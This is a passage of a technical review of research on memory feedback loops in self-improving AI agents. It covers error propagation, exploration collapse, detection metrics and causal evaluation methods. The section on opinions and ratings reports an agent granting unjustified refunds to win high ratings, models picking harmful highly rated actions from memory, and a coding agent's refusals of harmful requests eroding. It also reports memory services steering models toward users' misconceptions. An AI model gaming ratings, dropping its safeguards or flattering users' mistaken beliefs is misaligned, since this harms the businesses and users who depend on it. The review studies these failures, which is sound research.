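| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. Using a language model to filter what was stored nearly doubled success on hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than it did with only its starting store, which contained only correct driving paths.

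A further test showed that errors in the driving agent's store build up. For each task, the researchers kept the same retrieved record but replaced the agent's recorded path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better with the corrected records. This advantage grew as the agent worked under the two looser policies, but it disappeared under the strict policy, where the agent did slightly better with its own records after about 2,000 tasks. Since only the content of the records differed, this is stronger evidence of spreading errors than a correlation between bad records and bad results.

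Xiong and colleagues also tested two deletion rules, one of which removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved. With the language-model filter, this rule cut the hospital agent's store from 1,881 records to 379, while accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 30.3%. Most of the deleted records added little to average success, although some could have mattered for unusual questions.

The other rule removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When results were judged against the correct answers, success rose for all three agents, with the intrusion detector going from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, success fell from 60.7% to 53.1% for the intrusion detector and from 37.0% to 34.0% for the driving agent. Deleting records based on their past results therefore has the same weakness as ranking them by self-grades.

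### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Many systems condense attempts into lessons and revise the lessons as more attempts arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, revising them after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19.

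According to the abstract, the model failed 54% of the puzzles, but the results show that it still solved about that share. The puzzles were chosen from those the model had already solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which could explain a small drop in accuracy, but not the whole drop, because accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once.

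To find out which part of the revision does the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of solutions under different restrictions.

| What the model could do after each solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
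| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier lessons breaks the loop inside the store, because a mistake in one lesson can no longer influence the next. Among the stores that only grow, this gained 20 points. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Banning edits gained 20.8 points when the model could still delete lessons, but only 6.8 when it could not. The best version with lessons still scored 6.6 points below the raw records, since writing a lesson loses some information.

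Raw records also did well on household tasks in a text simulator, where GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with all the raw records. With three systems that write lessons from the agent's own attempts, it succeeded between 58% and 79% of the time. But lessons sometimes did better, as on tasks that involve everyday apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one of these systems, 66% with all the raw records and 68% without memory. The paper's overall scoring favours raw records because it counts a lesson-writing system as beaten if any one of several raw-record variants outperforms it.

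More capable models delayed or reduced the problem but did not avoid it. Four models had full control over their own memory, so they could inspect, revise and delete entries.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the best score exaggerates it, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Two models ended with lower scores than they had without memory, one scored about the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still ended eight points higher.

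Zhang and colleagues found that lessons go wrong in three ways: the model merges attempts at different kinds of task, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits the lesson too closely to a few examples. When they repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A test on familiar tasks would miss this form of narrowing.

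### An error that outlives its note

Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not stop the agent from repeating the mistake. Suppose a shopping agent has a stored note to skip the page where it should choose a product's size. The agent follows the note in ten purchases and stores a record of each. If someone then deletes the note, the agent may infer the same rule from the ten records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

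To look for errors passing from old notes to new ones, Wang and colleagues tracked which notes an agent had read before producing each record, and which records it later used to write new notes. They flagged a note if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the note than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, notes descended from a flagged note were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could lower the success rates for both the old and the new note without any error passing between them, and the researchers accept that they found only an association.

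They also tested how much a bad rule harms the agent that reads it. On 30 app tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. A loop requires the agent to act on the bad rule, but in this test the agent completed only one fewer task with wrong rules than with none.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores raw records and results but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either reads the retrieved records directly or uses them to write guidance that it discards afterwards. The guidance may describe actions to imitate, a plan or mistakes to avoid. A selection rule favours whichever option has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried.

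Wang and colleagues tested three open models on household, shopping and elementary science tasks. Each agent worked through ten rounds of 50 tasks, and the researchers measured success on separate tasks with the memory frozen.

| Memory | Average success over nine settings |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and raw records | 49.3% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% |

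Agents with stored lessons beat the agent without memory in all nine settings, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. Agents with raw records did too, but adding lessons to the raw records lowered the average by about four points.

A more direct comparison gave agents the same kind of temporary guidance but varied whether they kept it. On household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Stored guidance also competes with other entries for space in the context, so recurring errors don't explain the whole gap. Anti-Persistence doesn't completely break the loop, because the raw records still show what the agent did under earlier guidance.

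### A better average and a lower best score

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on variety. It used Gemini 3 Flash to compare an agent without memory to Reflexion, an agent that writes a short reflection after each attempt and reads it before the next. Each agent made 20 attempts of ten steps in a maze of 25 rooms. Reflexion settled on a corridor that led to a reward of 40 points and never found the room worth 80. The agent without memory explored more widely and occasionally found that room.

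Results were similar in three text adventure games. In most cases, Reflexion had the higher average over 50 attempts but the lower best score, a pattern Li and colleagues call "exploration collapse". A best score is a noisy measure because it depends on a single attempt. But in the maze, Reflexion also visited fewer rooms, which is a more direct measure of exploration.

Despite its narrower behaviour, Reflexion had a higher average score over the last five attempts than the memoryless agent in each of nine text games. In Zork1, for example, it averaged 59.8 points, compared with 39.8. Whether variety or average performance matters more depends on the job. Variety helps a programmer who can test ten proposed fixes and keep the best one, while average performance matters more to a customer whose agent gets one chance to book a flight.

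Reflexion has no usage-based score, so its narrowing comes from the loop between behaviour and experience. A reflection describes what the agent did but doesn't list what it left untried. APEX adds such a list as a map of milestones, such as collecting a lantern, with arrows showing which milestones must come first. The map also records how often the agent has attempted each milestone, the average reward and how much the reward varied.

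When several milestones are available, APEX draws a random value for each from a normal distribution with

mean = r̄ and standard deviation = √(Var / n)

where r̄ is the average reward, Var its variance and n the number of attempts. The agent pursues the milestone with the highest draw, and milestones without any attempts go first. Suppose one milestone has an average reward of 10 and a variance of 4 after 20 attempts, while another has an average of 8 and a variance of 32 after two. The second has the lower average, but it wins about 31% of the draws because its value is still so uncertain.

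Every five attempts, a language model also reads summaries of recent play and adds milestones to the map for actions that were available but that the agent never pursued. In the game Pentari, it added a milestone for opening a chest that the agent had seen in earlier attempts. The average score then rose from 28 to 43, a level Reflexion never reached.

APEX had the highest final average in all nine games. The step that adds untried actions helped far more in some games than in others. Without it, APEX's score fell from 29 to 5 in Ztuu, but only from 73 to 65 in Zork1. APEX also led on all five groups of web tasks, while Reflexion did worse than the memoryless agent on three of them. The web results measure only success, so they don't show whether a wider range of behaviour caused the improvement.

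The ARC-AGI experiment contains similar evidence of narrowing, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a loss of coverage. They took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. After one round of writing lessons, average accuracy was almost the same, at 55.1% compared with 58.5%, but the number of puzzles solved at least once in ten runs fell from 33 to 22. These figures imply that the model solved those 22 about 83% of the time on average and never solved the other 11. Some of this fall is due to selection, since a second set of ten runs without memory would probably also miss a few of the 33. After ten rounds, average accuracy had fallen to 38.5%, and 20 puzzles were solved at least once.

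Behaviour can also narrow when an agent's work changes. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a skill library of limited size and moved them from one branch of mathematics to another. New skills displaced old ones, and the agents used a smaller range of their earlier skills. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on algebra problems also fell as it moved on to later subjects, so the library had lost skills it still needed, not just ones irrelevant to the current subject. Merging related skills instead of discarding them largely prevented this.

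### Opinions and ratings in memory

Memory can also steer an agent towards what a user believes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They passed the conversations to three commercial memory services (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), then asked a model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

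On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it read the whole conversation. When it used memories from the three services instead, it switched 41.2%, 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On science questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and between 2.6% and 3.7% of the time with the services.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the difference to the step that extracts short memories from a conversation. This step tends to keep what the user said and drop the context that would correct it. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or objected to it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake.

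Stored opinions can also help. When the user's view was correct, memory turned 72% to 87% of initially wrong answers to moral questions into right ones. The effect on success depends on whether the user's view is correct. These experiments involve one conversation followed by one question, so they measure how strongly a memory steers an answer, not how the effect grows over many rounds.

An earlier version of *Recalling Too Well*, written for the ICLR conference, also tested creative answers. With the memory services, these answers were 87% to 91% aligned with preferences the user had stated earlier that were unrelated to the request, compared with 47% to 55% with the chat history. A person who asks for many stories might therefore keep getting ones about the same hobby. But alignment doesn't measure variety, and stories for users with different hobbies would differ more from each other.

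Ratings from users can create a loop that lasts longer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, which stored its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten separate requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

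Here an early success became a habit, much as in the bandit models. The rating accurately recorded that the customer was pleased, but it didn't measure whether the refund was justified. A jump at round 60 in a test with ten requests is limited evidence. In a larger test, seven leading models read past experiences that the researchers had written by hand. Several, including GPT-5, chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without memory. That test shows how models respond to such memories, but not how often agents would write them.

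Memory can also weaken safety when ratings are not involved. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The experiment has no control with unrelated text of the same length, so either the strategies or the longer prompt could have caused the drop.

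Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%. In the tests with hand-written experiences, a similar instruction reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The instruction weakens the effect of memory on the agent's actions, but most of that effect remains.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

A system can also test whether a lesson works beyond the task that produced it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires each proposed lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check for it. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on 40 test cases. Eight are cases where it should help, 16 are designed to expose a rule that is too broad, and 16 are tasks the agent could already solve.

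The agent stores the lesson only if it helps enough in the first group and does little harm in the others. If the failures share a pattern, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 helped enough but failed the other tests, with an average failure rate of 22.8% on the cases meant to expose overly broad rules. The agent would have stored these lessons if they had been tested only on tasks similar to the original.

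Overall, 3.6% of the lessons the system stored were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers removed the cases meant to expose broad rules. The full system succeeded on 39.8% of web tasks, compared with 37.4% without these cases and 36.7% when a language model's judgment replaced the executable checks. The last result fits the other evidence on self-grades.

These tests take a lot of computation, because an agent may propose three lessons after a single task, and checking them requires up to 120 test cases, each run with and without the lesson. The method also needs tasks whose results a program can check. It doesn't measure variety, so a store could fill with reliable lessons that all lead the agent to the same approach.

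### Agents that share one store

Little direct evidence supports the prediction that agents with a shared store become more alike. Zhao and colleagues tested G-Memory, a system in which several cooperating agents share experience. On household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, altering the raw records lowered success, whether the records came from a prepared collection or the agents' own work. Altering the condensed lessons had only a small effect. The raw records mattered less on a fact-checking task.

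These results show that agents follow the raw records they share, which is one condition for the prediction. But Zhao and colleagues measured the group's success, not how similar its members became.

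## How can narrowing be detected?

An agent can keep succeeding at the same rate while it uses fewer memory entries or tries fewer approaches, so success rates alone won't reveal narrowing. Detecting it requires separate measures of which entries the agent uses, what those entries contain and how the agent behaves. A further test is needed to establish whether a feedback loop is the cause.

### Measuring use, content and behaviour

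The Gini coefficient and the effective number of entries measure how concentrated an agent's use of its store is. Coverage measures the share of the store that the agent has retrieved at least once. All three also change when the tasks change. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same 50 to 90 test queries on successive saved copies of a store. If the Gini coefficient rises under identical queries, a change in tasks can't be the reason, although growth of the store might be.

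The share of entries that have a near-duplicate is a better measure of narrowing in content than average similarity, which barely responds to copies. Suppose a store holds 50 lessons, each saved twice. Only 50 of the 4,950 pairs among its 100 entries are copies. If different lessons have a similarity of 0.30 and copies have a similarity of 1, the average is 0.307, almost the same as the 0.30 in a store without copies. The share of entries with a near-duplicate, however, is 100%. The distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour also works, since it falls to zero.

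No measure of similarity separates true entries from false ones. Filters against planted text don't help either when the agent writes the errors. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the agent wrote every false entry after the start, so a detector trained to recognise injected content would have had nothing to find.

To detect narrowing in an agent's behaviour, one can give it the same task several times and count the strategies it uses. This requires deciding what counts as a different strategy, such as a different tool or a different route through a website. The formula for the effective number of entries then works for strategies as well. An agent that uses three strategies in 80%, 10% and 10% of attempts has an effective number of about 1.5.

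Best-of-several success is easier to measure because it doesn't require a list of strategies. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of their attempts at ten tasks. One always solves the same five tasks, while the other has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at any task. With four attempts per task, the first still solves five, but the second solves 9.4 on average. Randomness also raises this score, so the average success rate should appear next to it.

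The store has to stay fixed during these repeated attempts. Ye and colleagues point out that best-of-several measures don't apply directly to separate runs of a self-improving agent. By the time two runs reach the same task, their stores differ, so the attempts no longer come from the same agent.

### Can similarity warn of a decline?

These measures would be especially useful if they changed before accuracy fell. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they do, using 805 snapshots of memory stores from 154 series. Other researchers had released the snapshots with their study of how lessons get worse with rewriting. The snapshots covered 13 memory methods and tasks involving households, apps, science, shopping and ARC-AGI puzzles.

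Before examining accuracy at each checkpoint, they registered 14 measures, including average similarity, near-duplicates and the Gini coefficient of retrieval. They also fixed which direction of change would count as a warning. An algorithm then located the first shift in each measure and the first drop in accuracy. The lead is the number of tasks between the two:

lead = N(accuracy) − N(measure)

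A positive lead means that the store changed first.

No measure passed the registered test. Nearest-neighbour distance came closest, with a median lead of 50 tasks. Its p-value was 0.0053 before correcting for the number of tests and 0.105 after. Average similarity had a median lead of zero.

The test had little power to detect a real warning sign, because a lead can be measured only in series where the algorithm finds both changes. It found both in at most 18 series for any measure, and in only seven for average similarity.

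In a secondary analysis, Gupta and colleagues measured leads relative to the checkpoint right after peak accuracy instead of the drop in accuracy, which gave them more series to compare. Nearest-neighbour distance again had a median lead of 50 tasks, across 51 series. The 99th percentile of similarity, which tracks the most similar pairs, led by 75 tasks. Entries were therefore crowding together locally, although average similarity still had no lead. The Gini coefficient of retrieval led by 92 to 100 tasks, but in only 9 to 13 series.

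However, the number of stored entries also had a lead of 50 tasks. Stores usually grow as agents work, so a measure that only follows store size can look like a warning. Most of the evidence also came from two benchmarks, which supplied 45 of the 51 series for nearest-neighbour distance.

The patterns did not carry over to new runs. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict when accuracy would fall below that of an agent without memory, then applied them unchanged to streams of 5,000 crafting tasks. For size-limited stores that never collapsed, 56.9% of the classifiers' decisions were false alarms. At checkpoints where success had already fallen to zero, the classifiers detected the failure in only 18% of their decisions.

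That failure occurred because the agent placed its whole store in every prompt, and the store outgrew the 272,000 tokens that GPT-5.4-mini could read. Extrapolating from the early growth in tokens predicted an overflow at about task 2,055, close to the estimated crossing of that limit at task 2,102. Because this agent retrieved nothing selectively, its failure is little evidence about narrowing of use. The classifiers also had no retrieval measures for these runs.

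Similarity measures can describe a memory store correctly even if they don't predict accuracy. An agent may store hundreds of near-duplicate memories and do well as long as its tasks need the lesson those memories repeat.

### Replaying the same tasks

Frequent use of a few entries is also hard to interpret, because many tasks may need the same entry. A replay test checks whether the retrieval method is the cause by giving identical tasks to copies of an agent that differ only in how they retrieve entries.

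The experimenter first saves the store with all its scores and timestamps, along with the state of the test environment. The same tasks then run on four copies:

- The first uses the normal retrieval rule.
- The second has its usage-based terms switched off. In MemRL this means setting λ to zero, and in Generative Agents it means measuring recency from when a memory was created.
- The third retrieves the same number of entries at random.
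- The fourth has no memory.

The stores stay fixed during this first comparison, so every copy with memory has the same entries available for each task.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Use is equally concentrated with the usage-based terms on or off | The tasks or the geometry of the vectors cause the concentration |
| The terms concentrate use and raise success | Past use helps to identify good entries |
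| The terms concentrate use and lower success | Popularity bias |
| Random entries work as well as retrieved ones | The choice of entries matters little for these tasks |
| The agent does as well without memory | The store adds nothing on these tasks |

An experiment with a fixed store tests only the current ranking. To see whether concentration grows, the experimenter then lets each copy update its scores and write its own entries. Some copies should also start from the original store, because switching off the usage-based terms late doesn't undo their influence on entries the agent has already written.

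A comparison can easily change more than one thing by accident. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, compared an agent that searched its whole history by similarity with one that kept only the last five facts and returned the most recent. The first agent found the required fact 68.7 percentage points more often. When both could search only the last five facts, choosing by similarity instead of recency added only 15.5 points. The other 53.2 points came from access to facts that the second agent had discarded. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a fair comparison also needs the same model, task input, context budget, retrieval budget and computation.

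*COUNTERMEM* includes a control with shuffled retrieval, in which each decision gets records meant for another. If the experimenter only swaps the retrieved sets between tasks, each entry's retrieval count stays the same, and so does the Gini coefficient. Any change in success then comes from how well entries match tasks, not from how concentrated their use is.

The second control replaces memories with irrelevant text, because extra text can itself affect an agent. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models a passage about a mother who cooks dumplings and a cat on a sofa. The models solved 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks with the passage than without it, differences that could be due to chance. Irrelevant text therefore didn't explain the benefit of memory in that test, although the control was inexact because the passage differed in length from the memories it replaced. On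 other tasks, however, Zhao and colleagues found that garbled lessons worked about as well as real ones.

Comparing an agent's memory store with the raw history can show whether information has disappeared or only become harder to find. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory systems with three language models. On LongMemEval, every system scored below a plain two-round search of the original conversations. The study then gave the models only the stored entries that held the required evidence. For two systems, LightMem and MAGMA, this worked nearly as well as providing the original passages. Most of the evidence had survived in those two systems' stores, but retrieval often missed it.

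The average result can hide differences between kinds of task. One agent in *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) scored 3.46 points higher with a changing memory than with a frozen one, but 1.68 points lower when one group of tasks was left out. The result also depends on the rest of the system, because removing a component measures its contribution only in that configuration (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). For example, a usage-based score might do harm when the agent retrieves one entry but none when it retrieves ten.

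### Starting from different early histories

To measure how much early luck shaped a memory store, an experimenter needs several runs that start with the same entries but differ in task order or random events. A replay from one saved store can't show this. If usage-based scores preserve the effects of early luck, the most-used entries should overlap less between runs when those scores are switched on than when they are off.

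Task order alone can change which method looks best. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three methods learned from the same five episodes with the same settings and random seeds. Each method ranked first in one of the three task orders tested.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the histories more closely. It used one task as a probe and gave each agent 100 other tasks, most of which were likely to either help or interfere with the probe. It tested each agent on the probe every 6 to 12 tasks, without updating the agent's memory. All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

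One of these agents simply retrieved similar past attempts. On programming tasks, its later probe scores fell short of an early reference score by an average of 11.5 points after mostly helpful histories and 18.1 points after mostly interfering ones. On tool-use tasks, the shortfalls were nearly equal, at 4.9 and 4.6 points. The measure includes drops but not gains, so random variation alone produces a positive number. The difference between histories is therefore more informative than either number by itself.

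Results can also differ between runs that use the same task order. Ye and colleagues ran two memory methods and an agent without memory three times each on 12 groups of web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, success rates varied more between runs with memory than without it. An unintended strategy for estimating distances spread further in runs where the agent happened to store it earlier, which is what a self-reinforcing loop would produce.

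Three runs are too few to measure most differences. On map tasks, the success rate with ReasoningBank had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. If two retrieval rules both vary this much, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real five-point difference could easily go unnoticed. With 20 runs each, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. Experimenters should also report the result of every run, because an average can hide a split between very good and very bad runs.

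### Why a shared seed is not new evidence

A random seed is the number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices. Using the same seed for several copies of an agent makes a comparison more precise, because every copy starts in the same conditions. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) used this design to test an embodied agent, one that acts on physical objects, in 100 episodes. In 29 of them, the agent succeeded with retrieval while all four versions without it failed, a pattern that averages alone would not have revealed.

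But copies that share a seed are also affected by the same chance events. Suppose an entry happens to succeed early in one history, and an experimenter tests five retrieval rules from that point on. If the entry stays ahead under all five, the results are not independent confirmations, because they all follow from the same lucky success. The experimenter can fairly compare the rules within that history, but needs new histories to tell whether the difference holds more generally.

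Tasks in the same run are not independent either, because they draw on the same store. Suppose an experiment has ten runs of 100 tasks, and results within a run have an average correlation of 0.05. The 1,000 results then carry about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 99 · 0.05) ≈ 168

independent results. Huang allows for this by resampling whole episodes when calculating uncertainty, since two queries about the same stream of facts are related.

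Overlapping evidence can look stronger than it is. Gupta and colleagues' 18% detection rate comes from 72 decisions about only 12 checkpoints, all from one run with one seed and one task order. Ye and colleagues' 24 comparisons also overlap, because both memory methods share three baseline runs for each group of tasks. In one group, the baseline runs happened to finish within 0.63 points of each other, which made both methods look more than five times as variable as the baseline.

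### Correcting what the log leaves out

Replays take time, and they can't cover tasks with lasting effects on people. Logs are quicker to analyze, but they reflect the retriever's choices as well as the merit of the entries.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 comparable tasks. For each task, the retriever shows the agent entry A with probability 0.9 and entry B with probability 0.1. An entry's probability of being shown is called its propensity.

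| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Successes in the log | 450 | 60 |
| Successes divided by propensity | 500 | 600 |
| Corrected success rate | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A system that counts successes would strongly favour A, although B helps more often when the agent uses it. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each success by the probability of the exposure that produced it. A success with B counts as ten, because the retriever gave B only one chance in ten. For n tasks, the estimated success rate is

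r = (1/n) · Σ yₜ / pₜ

The sum covers the tasks on which the agent saw the entry. The outcome yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and pₜ is the entry's propensity on task t.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought this method to recommender systems from survey sampling and the study of medical treatments. They built a film dataset in which they knew every rating, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings the least likely to be revealed. They compared two sets of predictions, one with five-star predictions for some one-star films and the other with five-star predictions for some four-star films.

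The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Measured only on the revealed ratings, they were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Propensity weighting recovered the true values. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied the same idea to search engines, where people rarely look far down the list. If people look at a position only one time in five, a click there counts as five clicks. The method also improved results on a working search engine.

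In the example with A and B, dividing successes by exposures would give the same answer, since 450 of 900 is 0.5 and 60 of 100 is 0.6. This fails when the retriever tends to expose one entry on easier tasks and the other on harder ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the retriever exposes A with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, and B with probability 0.1 on easy tasks and 0.9 on hard ones.

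| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 500 easy tasks | 360 of 450 exposures | 45 of 50 exposures |
| Successes on 500 hard tasks | 15 of 50 exposures | 180 of 450 exposures |
| Success per exposure | 75% | 45% |
| Corrected success rate | 55% | 65% |

B does better on both kinds of task, but A looks far better per exposure because the agent mostly used it on easy tasks. MemRL's usefulness score has this weakness because it is a running average of results over exposures. *When to Forget* (2026) tested a similar success score and found that it works when an agent picks 8 of 100 memories at random. Random choice removes any link between difficulty and exposure, so that test doesn't show how the score would perform with an ordinary retriever.

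Another way to account for a task's difficulty is to also run it without memory. *Live-Evo* (2026) describes an agent that repeats every task without the retrieved guidance and compares the results. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes a system that generates the answer without memory in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. This comparison helps distinguish a hard question from a harmful memory, but it measures only the combined effect of all the memories in the context.

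Propensity weighting doesn't fully solve that problem either, because the weights correct for how often the retriever exposed B but not for which entries it exposed alongside B. If B usually appears next to a very good entry, that entry still raises B's corrected rate.

Corrected rates are also less certain when exposures are rare. In the first example, the standard error is about 0.017 for A and 0.075 for B, so B's lead of 0.1 could be luck. One reason is that the number of exposures varies. If the retriever happened to expose B 120 times and 72 of those tasks succeeded, the formula would give 0.72, although B still succeeded on 60% of its exposures. A self-normalised version replaces n with the sum of the weights:

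r = (Σ yₜ / pₜ) / (Σ 1 / pₜ)

This gives 0.6 again and lowers B's standard error to about 0.049. Schnabel and colleagues note that this version is slightly biased but often varies less.

The propensities also have to be correct, and Chen and colleagues describe estimating them for exposure bias as an unsolved problem. If the log recorded B's propensity as 0.15 instead of 0.1, the first formula would return 0.4, and A would win. The problem is easier for agents, because their designers control the retrieval rule. If the rule involves chance, the system can calculate each propensity and save it. It should do this at the moment of retrieval, because later updates change the scores the propensity is based on.

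### Entries the retriever never shows

Most retrievers are deterministic. For a given task, a fixed top-k rule shows an entry with probability 1 if it ranks in the top k and 0 otherwise. An entry whose probability of being shown (its propensity) is zero has no recorded successes to weight, so no weighting can estimate its merit from the log. The log also lacks a comparison for entries that the retriever always shows, because it contains no similar tasks without them.

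*Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) studies the same problem in search and recommendation. A list of k items always leaves something out, but a system that varies its lists can give every item some chance of being shown. The propensity then depends on all the lists the system might have shown. If an item appears in one of two equally likely lists and users look at everything shown, its propensity is 0.5, so each click on it counts twice. Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved that this estimate is unbiased as long as every relevant item has some chance of appearing where users will look. In their experiments, a system that learned from five-item lists this way did as well as one that learned from complete lists.

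Zero propensities are common in agent memory. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found that the retriever never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer a question on LongMemEval, and 67% on LoCoMo. Of the 113 needed memories in the main LongMemEval test, the retriever never returned 61 and returned 37 of them over 80% of the time. Only nine had propensities between 0.1 and 0.8, the range in which a log contains plenty of outcomes both with and without a memory.

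Deleting entries at random is a poor way to measure the value of memories that are rarely retrieved. When Behnam and Wang did this, the retrieved context stayed the same 52.2% of the time, so the answer provided no information about the missing entry. Using the resulting estimates to choose which memories to delete selected required ones about as often as random selection would. If a memory never reaches the context, its estimated benefit is close to zero whether it is useless or essential, and an agent that deletes low-scoring entries would treat both the same way.

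## How can an agent test memories it rarely retrieves?

To find out how useful a rarely retrieved memory is, an agent has to retrieve it on some tasks where its usual rule would have picked something else. Any such trial may make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, so the system needs a way to decide which memories to try and when.

*UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever that learns from trials of this kind. In one example, a shopping agent is looking for a waterproof backpack under $60. Without memory, the agent buys one for $49. With the most similar memory in its context, it follows an old recommendation and buys one for $89. A memory less similar to the request advises using the price filter, but only a trial would show whether it helps.

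### Comparing memories with no memory

UpliftMem judges memories by running the same task twice, once with them and once without:

uplift = result with the memories − result without memory

The result is the task score, plus a bonus if the agent succeeds efficiently. On an easy task the agent succeeds both times, so the memories get little or no credit. This avoids the main weakness of a plain success rate, which favours entries that the agent happens to use on easy tasks.

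A single comparison is weak evidence, though. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with certain memories and 50% of the time without them. In a single pair of runs, it will do better with the memories 30% of the time, better without them 20% of the time, and equally well otherwise. UpliftMem therefore trains a small language model, called the scorer, to predict uplift from the text of the task and the memories, so that a result for one set of memories also informs predictions about similar sets. The model that performs the tasks doesn't change.

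The scorer rates whole sets because memories can repeat, contradict or complete each other. When Liang and colleagues had it rate each memory separately, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on their main retrieval test.

During training, the retriever builds a set one memory at a time. It chooses each addition at random, with a probability proportional to e^(gain/T), where the gain is the predicted improvement and the temperature T controls how greedy the choice is. Stopping is also an option, with a gain of zero. The paper derives an upper limit on the chance that the retriever ends up with a particular set:

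chance ≤ Σ e^(−d/T)

The sum covers every order in which the retriever could assemble the set. For each order, d adds up how far each choice fell short of the best option available at that step.

Suppose two memories are useful only together, because one names the right database table and the other the right column. The scorer predicts that either one alone would lower the result by 0.5, so the first addition always looks worse than stopping. With T = 0.1, each of the two orders of adding them has a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or 0.67%, so the retriever returns the pair at most 1.3% of the time. In 100 independent attempts at the same task, there is at least a 26% chance that it never returns the pair, even if the scorer correctly predicts that the pair would help.

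An underrated set has the same problem, because its low rating prevents the runs that would correct it. The paper also proves that if results for other sets carry no information about this one, no method can reliably tell whether it helps or harms. In the example, any method would be wrong at least 13% of the time in the worst case. The scorer can reduce this risk by generalising from other sets, but only if similar text predicts similar usefulness.

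### Choosing trials that could change a decision

UpliftMem adds deliberate trials to its training. After every 400 tasks, it considers variants of the memory sets it retrieved, each with one memory added, removed or replaced, and runs up to 300 of them.

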